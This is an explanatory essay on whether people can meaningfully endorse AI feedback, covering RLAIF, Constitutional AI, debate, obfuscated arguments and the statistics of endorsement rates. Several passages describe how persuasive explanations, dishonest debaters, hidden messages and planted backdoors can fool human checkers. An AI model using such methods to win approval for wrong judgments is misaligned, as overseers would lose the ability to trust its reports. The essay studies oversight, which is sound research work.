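# Can people vouch for AI feedback they could not have written themselves?

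## AI feedback and the case for human endorsement

In AI feedback, an AI system judges AI output, and developers use the judgment to train or grade a model. The judgment may be a preference between two answers, a score, a critique (a statement of what is wrong with an answer) or a rewritten answer. People did this work first, but developers began to hand it to AI systems on a large scale around 2022, mostly because AI judgments cost far less, and partly because some looked better than human ones.

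Human ratings were supposed to tie a model's behaviour to what people want. If an AI system gives the ratings instead, and its ratings sometimes differ from those people would have given, developers need another way to connect the model's behaviour to what people want. One proposal is that people can review the AI's judgments and approve them. An endorsement is a person's approval of one particular AI judgment after seeing it. Certification is a developer's decision to rely on a whole body of AI feedback because people have endorsed all of it or a sample.

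### How human ratings train a model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) compares how two models continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The raw Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders and a deadline for internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

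Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that can follow a user's questions. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict ratings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

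The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number, *r(x, y)*. The usual formula turns the difference between two such numbers into a predicted choice:

P(rater prefers *y₁* to *y₂*) = σ(*r(x, y₁)* − *r(x, y₂)*)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts *r* until the formula assigns high probability to the raters' choices.

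So even in RLHF, a reward model that predicts the rater's judgments, rather than the rater, scores most of the answers that shape the final model. Lambert stresses that these predictions are only a proxy, and that a model trained too hard against them can keep gaining reward while its answers get worse.

### How AI feedback takes the raters' place

AI feedback changes where the comparisons come from and can leave every later step unchanged. In a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an AI's probability of preferring *y₁* to *y₂* replaces the human probability. The review adds that bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can then distort the goal of training.

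In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported the earliest large use of AI feedback on record. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without using any human labels for harm. In place of the labels, they wrote sixteen short principles, the "constitution". One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

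Their method has two stages. In the critique stage, a model already trained to be helpful gets a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app. The researchers then instruct it to criticise that answer under one of the principles, and it writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the answer, it advises against the hacking. The researchers ran four such rounds on each of 182,831 prompts and trained a fresh model on the rewrites and on ordinary helpful answers.

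In the comparison stage, that new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads both answers together with a randomly drawn principle, and the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the label. The researchers trained a reward model on these 182,831 AI labels on harm and 135,296 comparisons that people made on helpfulness, then proceeded as in RLHF.

In earlier work, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers only to pick the more harmless answer, and they had often rewarded evasive ones like "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues regarded this as a fault. Their AI-trained model was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers who compared the models judged it more harmless than the ones trained on human harm labels. These crowdworkers seem to have approved a departure from earlier human ratings. But the researchers had also changed the instructions. They told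 the new crowdworkers that, if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection, so it is hard to say how the model would have fared under the old wording.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made a tighter comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained models from the same starting point on the same kind of data, once with human labels and once with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. The labelling model read a text and two candidate responses, then gave a probability for each response. For summaries, the best-performing prompt had the model write out its reasons first. The order of the responses affected the probabilities, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

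Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those of a baseline model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the rates were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But evaluators judged 88% of responses harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, compared with 76% for human labels.

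Lee and colleagues also checked the AI labels against existing human ratings. For summaries, the two matched 78% of the time, compared with an earlier estimate of 73–77% agreement between human raters. This comparison slightly favors the AI, because the researchers included only pairs where the human rater had reported high confidence. For harmlessness, the AI labels matched the human ones about 72% of the time at best, yet the model trained on them did better with human evaluators. Agreement with old ratings therefore seems to be a poor guide to label quality. The figures also don't show which of the differing labels were improvements and which were mistakes.

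By 2026, RLAIF is common. Lambert calls it "a default method" in the research literature on this kind of training, and says an AI judgment costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more. He also reports that companies still see human data as a substantial technical advantage, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most model providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it.

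AI judges are now also used in training where human comparisons are only part of the feedback. Many developers train with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria. Often one AI system writes the rubric for a particular prompt and another does the scoring. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports. The model is rewarded for ranking a report that people preferred above one they rejected, and for getting a good mark from an AI judge. It is penalized if its rubric is badly formatted. Only the ranking reward is based directly on human comparisons, and even there an AI judge assigns the score on each item.

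### What people might endorse

"Human endorsement" can mean quite different things in different proposals. A person might endorse a single judgment by reading the answer, the AI's verdict and its reason, and agreeing with the verdict. This is the most direct kind of endorsement, but it is too slow for large datasets. At one minute per label, reading the harm labels in *Constitutional AI* would take one person about 3,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work.

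The practical alternative is to have people endorse a sample and let it stand for the rest. But *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's public explanation of the method, lists as one drawback of human feedback that reviewing even a subset of outputs takes substantial time and resources. Lee and colleagues also note that as training proceeds, a model's answers drift away from the ones the original labels covered, so approval of earlier judgments is weaker evidence about later ones.

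The 78% figure comes from comparing AI labels with ratings that people had already given without seeing the AI's label or reasons. It does not measure endorsement, because a rater who would have changed their mind on seeing the reasons still counts as a disagreement.

People can also endorse the written principles. Sixteen sentences are easy to read, and Bai and colleagues present this as a merit of their approach, since nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of private ratings. They also say that they chose the principles in an ad hoc way and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* begins its criticism of RLHF by asking whose feedback it is, and the same question applies to the principles.

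Someone could approve of all sixteen principles and still dislike how a model applies them. When Bai and colleagues trained a model too long against their AI-labelled reward model, it gave answers that were overly harsh, or responded to most hostile prompts by assuring users that they were valued and cared for.

### The argument

The defence of AI feedback by way of endorsement runs as follows.

1. People can recognise some improvements that they could not have produced.
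2. They endorse the AI's improved judgments after seeing them.
3. A judgment that people endorse in this way remains answerable to human judgment.
4. So AI feedback may depart from the original human ratings without losing its grounding.

Evaluation is often easier than production. A reader who could never have found the flaw in a contract may see it at once when someone points to the clause. The recognition-production gap is the distance between what a person can correctly judge to be good and what that person could produce. The case for human endorsement depends on AI feedback falling within this gap.

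The move from endorsement to grounding depends mostly on what "answerable" means. A judgment is answerable to a person who approves it only if that person could have rejected it, for reasons that bear on whether it is right, and the rejection would have affected what the developer did next. On that reading, the rating that counts is the one a person would stand by after seeing the AI's evidence, and the rating they gave first has no special standing.

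*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a different standard. It defines *g* as the probability that people prefer one answer to another and *g̃* as the AI's version of that probability, and calls the AI feedback biased whenever *g̃* ≠ *g*. This definition is natural for someone who wants to recover what people actually choose, but it counts both corrections of careless ratings and new mistakes as bias. If *g* represents the early crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers, an AI labeller that prefers an explained refusal is biased, though according to the endorsement argument people may be glad of that bias.

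Departures from human judgment still carry some risk. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Careless human errors point in different directions and partly cancel out. An AI judge that departs from human judgment tends to do so in the same way thousands of times, which is very useful if the departure is an improvement and harmful if it isn't. The argument therefore depends heavily on people being able to tell whether a departure is an improvement.

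### The objection

The argument is that people endorse the AI's improved judgments, but this leaves open whether they also endorse judgments that are not improvements. AI judgments usually come with explanations, which can help people recognize good judgments but can also make bad ones look good. If people approve both, their approval does little to distinguish good judgments from bad ones.

In practice, the quality of a model's explanation doesn't always match the quality of its verdict. Bai and colleagues found that their model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the rewrites were generally less harmful. In its fourth critique of an exchange about stealing from a grocery store, the model objected that the talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the question suggested a child. For their larger models, skipping the critique made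 almost no difference to how harmless the rewrite was. They kept critiques partly because these might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but a reason can read well and have little to do with the quality of the result. In their data the reasons were often worse than the outcomes, whereas the objection is about convincing reasons given for bad outcomes.

In an invented example, a rater is checking a summary of a town's history that includes the sentence "The Tarn Street bridge opened in 1931." The sentence fits everything else in the summary, and the rater marks it accurate. An AI judge marks it inaccurate because of the date and cites a page in the council's records. The rater opens the page, finds an entry for the bridge's opening in May 1934, and agrees that the date is wrong.

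This case supports the argument most strongly. The rater would not have known which of several hundred pages to open, but needed only a minute to see that the AI was right. The final label contradicts the original human rating, and the rater endorses the change.

Now suppose the bridge really did open in 1931. A flood damaged it two years later, and the council closed it for repairs. The AI judge cites the same kind of page, with a genuine entry: "Tarn Street bridge opened to traffic, May 1934." An earlier page about the flood shows that this entry records the reopening. The rater opens the cited page, sees 1934 where the summary has 1931, and concedes again.

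The rater followed the citation, read the entry and found that it matched the AI's claim. Even with this effort, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. This is over-reliance, which means doing worse with AI help than without it when the AI is wrong. A log would show the same sequence in both episodes: a mark of "accurate", a challenge, a source, a check and a concession. If the developer uses both as training data, the reward model learns one true correction and one false one, each approved by a person.

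Checking the cited page still stops some errors. If the AI judge had cited a page that did not exist, or one about a different bridge, the rater would probably have kept the original mark. The misleading citation gets through because it passes this check. To catch it, the rater would have to search the other records for the bridge's history, which is the work the AI's help was meant to spare them.

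## Theory: when a good judgment is easier to recognise than to produce

The endorsement argument starts from the premise that people can recognise some improvements they could not have produced. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on a similar assumption, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, where "easier" might mean less labour or fewer insights. If so, people can train a system by rating its results, even on tasks they could not do themselves. They hoped for results like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended. It turned the game in AlphaGo's favour, and people could see which side won without understanding the move.

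Leike and colleagues also described a kind of task where evaluating an outcome is no easier than producing it. If the outcome is just "yes" or "no", a person has to answer the question themselves to check it. The researchers argued that users can address this by also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

Much AI feedback falls under this exception. A preference label is one of two letters, so a rater who learns only that an AI judge preferred answer A has to compare the answers from scratch. Any advantage has to come from what accompanies the label, such as a reason, a citation or a line number. The rater in the bridge example also went wrong on this accompanying material.

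In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave an example in which feedback is easier to check mainly because the model explains it. People are bad at finding bugs in code, which is why so much code has them. But if a model points to one line and names an input for which that line does the wrong thing, checking the claim is much easier than finding the bug would have been. Leike conceded that a person who confirms every bug the model reports still might not learn of all the bugs in the code.

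His essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* extends the principle to sports, smartphones, job performance and academic research. In its research example, writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 62% of the time, and even perfect agreement would not show that the committees were right.

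### Problems with quick checks

Computer science has a precise version of this idea. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone given them can check them in a split second.

Factoring belongs with a class of problems that computer scientists call NP. Roughly, a yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a piece of supporting evidence, a witness, that a computer can check quickly. In symbols:

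the answer to *x* is "yes" if and only if there is some *w* such that *V(x, w)* = 1

Here *w* is the witness and *V* is the quick checking procedure. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of *x*. P is the class of questions a computer can answer quickly without a witness. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean some questions have quick checks but no quick way to find the answer.

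Two features of the definition matter for AI feedback. Someone has to supply the witness, and, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, NP requires witnesses only for "yes" answers.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people take the wrong lesson from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are, by definition, easy to check. He says the claim that checking is easier than solving is much less impressive when it covers only this class than when it covers problems in general.

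In his counterexample, the task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since the program can just print a word and stop. But checking answers is impossible in general, because no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts, even with unlimited time.

One commenter answered with the example of a customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can meet the order by making a twelve-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the customer can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts can reject any program they aren't sure will halt.

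Other commenters suggest that the supplier provide evidence. For example, a program's author can state that it halts within a certain number of steps, and the customer can check this by running it for that many steps. With such evidence, Wentworth's problem looks much more like an NP problem. The customer will reject some good work that comes with poor evidence, but this is often acceptable.

Sending back doubtful cases helps only if the checker notices that they are doubtful. A further reply in the thread was that checking is hardest against an adversary who searches for cases that fool the checker. The adversary will skip programs that look doubtful and supply one that looks fine. A commenter on another of Wentworth's posts, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, said the risk comes from outputs that a reviewer feels sure about after overlooking something, but thought such cases were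 rare with a good reviewer.

Any process that generates many judgments and keeps those that people approve will also keep the mistakes that people fail to notice, so an adversary need not be malicious or even a person. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* accepts that adversarial inputs may be much harder to evaluate. Leike's example is a back door that someone can plant in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who does not know this trick could read the training code and miss the back door.

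In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth also considers his keyboard, carpet, water bottle and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find flaws that affected his life and that he would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to remove these flaws because buyers do not notice them.

A commenter replied that researching popular products mostly turns up clever features, and that with enough research anyone could improve almost anything. On this view, a product should be judged by whether it is good enough given the effort a buyer can reasonably make. Leike also uses consumer products as an example, and he admits in his essay that nutritional supplements are often bad because buyers have no laboratory to test them. He and Wentworth therefore agree that products can be bad when buyers cannot test them, but Leike treats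 this as an exception while Wentworth thinks it is the norm, and neither counts how often it happens.

Wentworth also asks which refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. He says that if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain model was best, he could not check it, because he does not understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. Another commenter objected that this is not a computational problem, so complexity theory has little bearing on it. That seems right, and it limits how much support premise 1 can get from NP, because many of the judgments in AI feedback, such as which of two answers is more helpful, are closer to choosing a refrigerator than to factoring a number.

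### Showing an error and ruling out errors

A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* drew a distinction that is more useful for AI feedback than the general claim that verification is easier than generation. The commenter, who was defending that claim, agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but said that if it has one and someone points it out, confirming this is usually easy.

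Someone who says an answer contains an error can show you the error as evidence. It is harder to show that an answer has no errors, because that claim covers every possible flaw, and looking at the answer again doesn't rule them all out. A commenter gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Even if the plan is innocent and you can see all of it, you have no easy way to confirm that nothing is hidden in it.

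Fixing errors one at a time does not show that none remain. Another commenter described a loop in which an AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI reports the next one. After each round, people know that one more error is gone, but not how many are left. When the reports stop, the code may be clean, or the AI may be unable to find the remaining errors.

The defender of the slogan challenged others to produce a security flaw that stays hard to recognise after someone has explained it. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that misbehave, and judged that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once shown them. The response was that nobody would notice the flaws that are truly hard to recognise, so failing to find any proves little. He answered that attacking the program can settle the matter. This is a good answer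 for software, but a rater checking whether a summary is fair has no comparable test.

Even a critique that points to a specific error can depend on a claim that something does not exist. The entry about the Tarn Street bridge was real, but it showed an error only if there had been no earlier opening, and one page of the records could not establish that. By contrast, if a program fails a test by returning 15 when the right answer is 12, no further document can show that the program is correct. Critiques are easy to check when their evidence is enough to settle the matter, but some only appear to have such evidence.

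### Critiques, approvals and rankings

A person who endorses a critique after seeing evidence that settles it has good reason to believe the flaw exists. The endorsement does not show that the flaw matters much or that the rest of the answer is sound. An AI judge could name five real but trivial flaws and miss the one that makes the answer useless. Revisions are harder to endorse than critiques because the person has to confirm that the rewrite removes the flaw without adding a new one.

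To vouch for an approval, such as "this summary is accurate" or a top mark for correctness, a person has to rule out every error. If they search and find none, they may well endorse it, but their endorsement is about as reliable as their search, which they could have done without the AI. An explanation can help by dividing the work. For example, it can match each sentence of the summary to a passage in the source, so that the person can check each match. They still have to look for anything important that the summary leaves out.

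Overall rankings combine these difficulties. Suppose an AI judge compares two summaries of a report on a town's water supply and prefers A because B gives the wrong figure for leakage. The rater checks the report, confirms the error and endorses the ranking. But A omits the report's main finding, that one reservoir is unsafe. The ranking is wrong even though the critique of B was correct and the rater checked it properly. To endorse the ranking safely, the rater needed to look for flaws in both summaries and decide how much each one mattered.

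This is awkward because the standard method trains on rankings of two answers. Rubrics partly avoid the problem by dividing a ranking into separate items. An item such as "states the date of the survey" is easy to check when the AI judge points to the sentence, but "contains no unsupported claims" is not easy to check. Someone also still has to decide whether the list is complete and how much weight each item deserves.

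### Debate

If people can check errors but cannot rule them out, one solution is to give someone else a reason to look for them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge. Each system's reward depends only on winning, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" describes its proposal as a ladder. On the lowest rung, a person can do the task. On the next, the person can judge a result once shown it. Above that, the person cannot spot a flaw without help but can recognise one that another system points out. The claimed flaw may itself be flawed, so the ladder continues. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The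 judge never compares every possible destination, but each side loses if it leaves a good reply unanswered.

Let *H* be the judge's verdict, *q* the question, *x* an answer and *y* an objection. A single AI that offers an answer for approval has to satisfy

there is some *x* such that *H(q, x)* = yes

A debate of two turns asks for more:

there is some *x* such that, for every *y*, *H(q, x, y)* = yes

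The second formula contains the "for every" that made "there is no error" so hard to check. The opponent picks the most damaging *y* it can find, so the judge does not have to go through them all. If the answer survives, this counts as evidence that no better objection exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the opponent is at finding objections.

Longer debates let the judge settle much harder questions. Suppose Alice gives a wrong figure for how many prime numbers there are below a billion. She must then give a figure for each half of the range, and at least one of these must also be wrong. Bob points to it, Alice divides that half again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, such debates can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a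 computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for these problems, the judge needs to inspect only a small part of the debate, and the size of that part grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Irving and colleagues present the complexity results only as analogies. For real debates they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. The prime-counting debate also depends on Bob knowing which half contains the error.

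### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described trying debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, by changing the rules. But they could not fix the problem that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of smaller ones. The honest debater uses a mathematical test to prove that it is such a product. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. At least one of the two claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can also say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong,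 though they can't tell which. A judge who checks a few steps of either argument will probably find nothing wrong.

A judge might see through this example, because factoring is known to be hard and the honest proof is easier. But Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They choose a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue for it, and repeat. A debater who does this for a wrong answer will have made several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

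Spot checks don't solve this. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is fatally wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If the conclusion would hold unless at least 100 steps were wrong, 20 checks of a failed argument would find an error about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument that is small enough to search, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They think many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

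The same problem can also lead people to reject correct judgments. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not break down into steps a layperson could verify. Similarly, an AI judge might be right about an answer because of patterns in its training data but have no explanation a rater could check. A careful rater would then be right not to endorse its judgment.

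### A reply with conditions

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each one a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If Alice cannot find fault with Bob's probabilities, Bob wins.

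This removes the benefit of hiding an error from oneself. In the RSA example, Bob could give each of the dishonest debater's two claims a probability of one half. To beat him, Alice would have to show which way one of these probabilities was wrong, and she does not know where the factors are either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

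They compare it to reviewing code. A reviewer often cannot find the bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the programmer supplies enough good tests, the reviewer's doubts about any one test matter little. If the code is so tangled that neither the programmer nor the reviewer can tell whether it works, the reviewer can express low confidence and win.

An honest Alice needs an argument that is both correct and stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the conclusion. Bob can defeat a correct but unstable argument by slightly doubting many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many vague judgments. Without stability, they say, an honest Bob still wins on average against false arguments, so the protocol errs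 towards rejecting arguments.

The guarantee also requires checkable evidence for both "yes" and "no" answers to the question, and training that brings both systems close to their best play. The proofs treat human judgment on the final, smallest questions as correct, though a rater can misread a small question too. The definition of stability has also needed repair. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error, which three of the authors found and fixed. The current version dates from July 2026.

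So debate could, in theory, help people vouch for some approvals and rankings as well as critiques, provided the judgment has a stable supporting argument. Experiments are needed to show whether human judges perform as well as the theory assumes.

### Mathematics

Formally checked mathematics is the clearest case in favour of premise 1. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. A theorem often covers infinitely many cases, so it is hard to confirm by looking that it has no counterexample, but the proof is a witness that it has none. A mathematician who could never have found the proof, and does not follow it, can still have excellent grounds for accepting it.

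Suppose a model writes several hundred mathematical papers and supplies Lean proofs for only some of them. Readers can rely much more on the papers with Lean proofs. For the others, someone has to read the argument and look for a gap, and Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

Even with formal checking, people must still confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. An expert may be able to do this quickly for a well-known conjecture, but for ordinary software it can be most of the work. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* considers hiring a contractor to write part of an app and says that expressing what you want in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code, or more. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalise the belief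 that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements someone has supplied. Checking has this advantage only after someone has supplied a precise statement.

Most AI feedback has no such statement. *Constitutional AI*'s principle about a wise and friendly person is easy to understand, but no program can confirm that a label follows from it.

### The gap in language models

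The theory so far concerns people who check an AI's work, but the AI judge is also evaluating something, and language models do not always find evaluation easier than generation. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) describes earlier work by West and colleagues, in which models were sometimes better at generating than at evaluating, and work by Song and colleagues, which found the opposite on certain tasks. A model may also judge that its own answer to a maths problem is wrong.

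Liu and colleagues compared 15 models as both writers and judges of answers, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the standard of correctness. Models that wrote better answers also tended to be better judges. The rank correlation was 0.97 on one set of mostly technical instructions and 0.84 on a more open-ended set, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These figures exclude about half of the comparisons in the first set and 58% in the second, because GPT-4o's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. The excluded comparisons probably include many of the close calls on which a rater would most want help. The correlation also only compares models with one another, so a model could rank first in both roles and still judge worse than it writes.

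## A calculation: how much an endorsement shows

An endorsement is like a positive result on a medical test, which means little if healthy people get it almost as often as sick ones. The true endorsement rate, *t*, is the share of correct AI judgments that people endorse. The false endorsement rate, *f*, is the share of wrong AI judgments that they endorse. If a share *π* of the AI's judgments is right to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

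share of endorsed judgments that are right = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The top of the fraction counts the right judgments that people endorse, and the bottom counts everything they endorse. An endorsement multiplies the odds that a judgment is right by *t/f*. If people endorse right and wrong judgments equally often, *t/f* is 1 and their endorsements carry no information, even if they read carefully.

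*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied the same rule to science, with a statistically significant result in place of the endorsement. In a reply with the same title, Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's proof of the title's claim was partly circular and that his model gave studies too little weight as evidence. Bayes' rule doesn't depend on that claim.

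### More approval, weaker evidence

The endorsement rates below are invented for illustration. Suppose an AI system revises 100 answers and 70 of the revisions are right. With plain explanations, people endorse 80% of the right revisions and 20% of the wrong ones. More persuasive explanations raise these rates to 95% and 60%.

| | Plain explanations | Persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right revisions that people endorse | 56 of 70 | 66.5 of 70 |
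| Wrong revisions that people endorse | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| All endorsements | 62 | 84.5 |
| Share of endorsed revisions that are right | 90% | 79% |

Approval has risen from 62% to about 85%, but people now approve three times as many wrong revisions. An endorsement multiplies the odds that a revision is right by only about 1.6, down from 4.

The raters may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or they may just have become readier to say yes. Psychologists separate these two changes using signal detection theory, in which the first is a loss of discrimination and the second is a shift in bias. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to people who take advice from AI. In its standard model, if raters discriminated as well as before but became ready enough to say yes that they endorsed 95% of right revisions, they would also endorse about 48% of wrong ones. About 82% of the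 revisions they endorsed would then be right, so readiness alone accounts for most of the fall in that share from 90% to 79%.

Approving more readily can be sensible. *Beyond AI advice* finds that when the AI is more accurate than the person, taking more of its advice improves the person's decisions. In the example, raters decide correctly in 80 of 100 cases with plain explanations and in 78.5 with persuasive ones, a small difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations often look only at accuracy and agreement with the AI, so they miss changes in how much evidence people require. Such a change should concern a developer who wants to use the approvals as evidence, though it may not matter to one who only wants good revisions.

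### What an approval rate hides

The approval rate is *πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*, so it depends on how often raters approve good feedback and how often they approve bad feedback, as well as on the quality of the feedback. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI judges. A judge that marks every answer correct gives a measured accuracy of 100%, however many answers are wrong.

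Less extreme cases can be almost as misleading. An approval rate of 62% means that 70% of the revisions are right under the plain-explanation rates, but only about 6% under the persuasive-explanation rates. This is because, with persuasive explanations, people would endorse 60% of the revisions even if all of them were wrong.

If the developer knows both rates, they can work backwards from the approval rate *A*:

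*π* = (*A* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues use this correction for AI judges, measuring the judge's error rates against a set of human labels that they treat as the truth. But here the reliability of human approval is in doubt, so the developer needs gold labels from another source, such as experts with much more time.

The correction also becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are close. An error of one percentage point in the approval rate shifts the estimate of *π* by 1.7 points with the first pair of rates and 2.9 points with the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the gap between the two rates for AI judges marking test answers. In biology, one judge had a gap of 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another, with a margin of error that included zero. At a gap of 0.09, a one-point error shifts the estimate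 by more than ten points. If people's error rates also vary this much with whose work they check, a developer who replaces the AI judge should measure those error rates again.

### Trying several explanations

An AI system can write many explanations for the same verdict. In this second illustrative example, it writes eight, and people read them until they approve one. Each explanation has an 80% chance of being approved if the verdict is right and a 20% chance if the verdict is wrong.

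If the attempts are independent, people reject a wrong verdict only when all eight explanations fail, so the false endorsement rate becomes

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

The true endorsement rate is then close to 100%. People endorse about 95 of the 100 revisions, and 70 of those (74%) are right. Since 70% were right before the review, it filtered out very little. Ioannidis gives a similar example, in which ten teams look for the same link between a gene and schizophrenia. If one of them finds a significant result, the link is hardly more likely to be real than it was before the research.

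The result is different if the AI also produces a new verdict on each attempt. Iyengar (2026) derives a formula for this case in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. When every question is equally hard, the share of approved verdicts that are right, which would be 90% here, stays the same however many attempts there are. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the same situation in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. More attempts produce more passing programs, but they cannot lower the chance that a passing program is wrong. If the verdict is fixed and only the explanation changes, more attempts make an approval less reliable, because each new explanation is another chance for a wrong verdict to be approved.

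The 83% figure is too high for most real cases, because attempts at the same verdict are not independent. Some mistakes are so obvious that no explanation will persuade a rater, and a rater who knows the relevant fact will reject all eight. Raters accept other mistakes on the first attempt, so the remaining explanations add nothing. Iyengar shows how large this effect can be in a different setting, where a small language model attempts competition maths problems. The model solves the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but the measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

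Iyengar also models repeated checks by giving each answer its own chance of fooling the judge. For the eight explanations, this model gives a false endorsement rate of 64% if these chances have a moderate spread, and about 78% of endorsed revisions are right. That is better than 74% but well below the 90% from a single attempt. The calculation assumes that the AI does not learn from refusals. If it learns which explanations raters accept, as it could from training on approval, later attempts may succeed more often than the first.

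Selection can also weaken formal guarantees. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) tests statistical guarantees for automatic checkers of a model's reasoning. When the best of 32 attempts was selected, the error rate among accepted attempts was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of four cases, although the guarantee still failed no more often overall than allowed.

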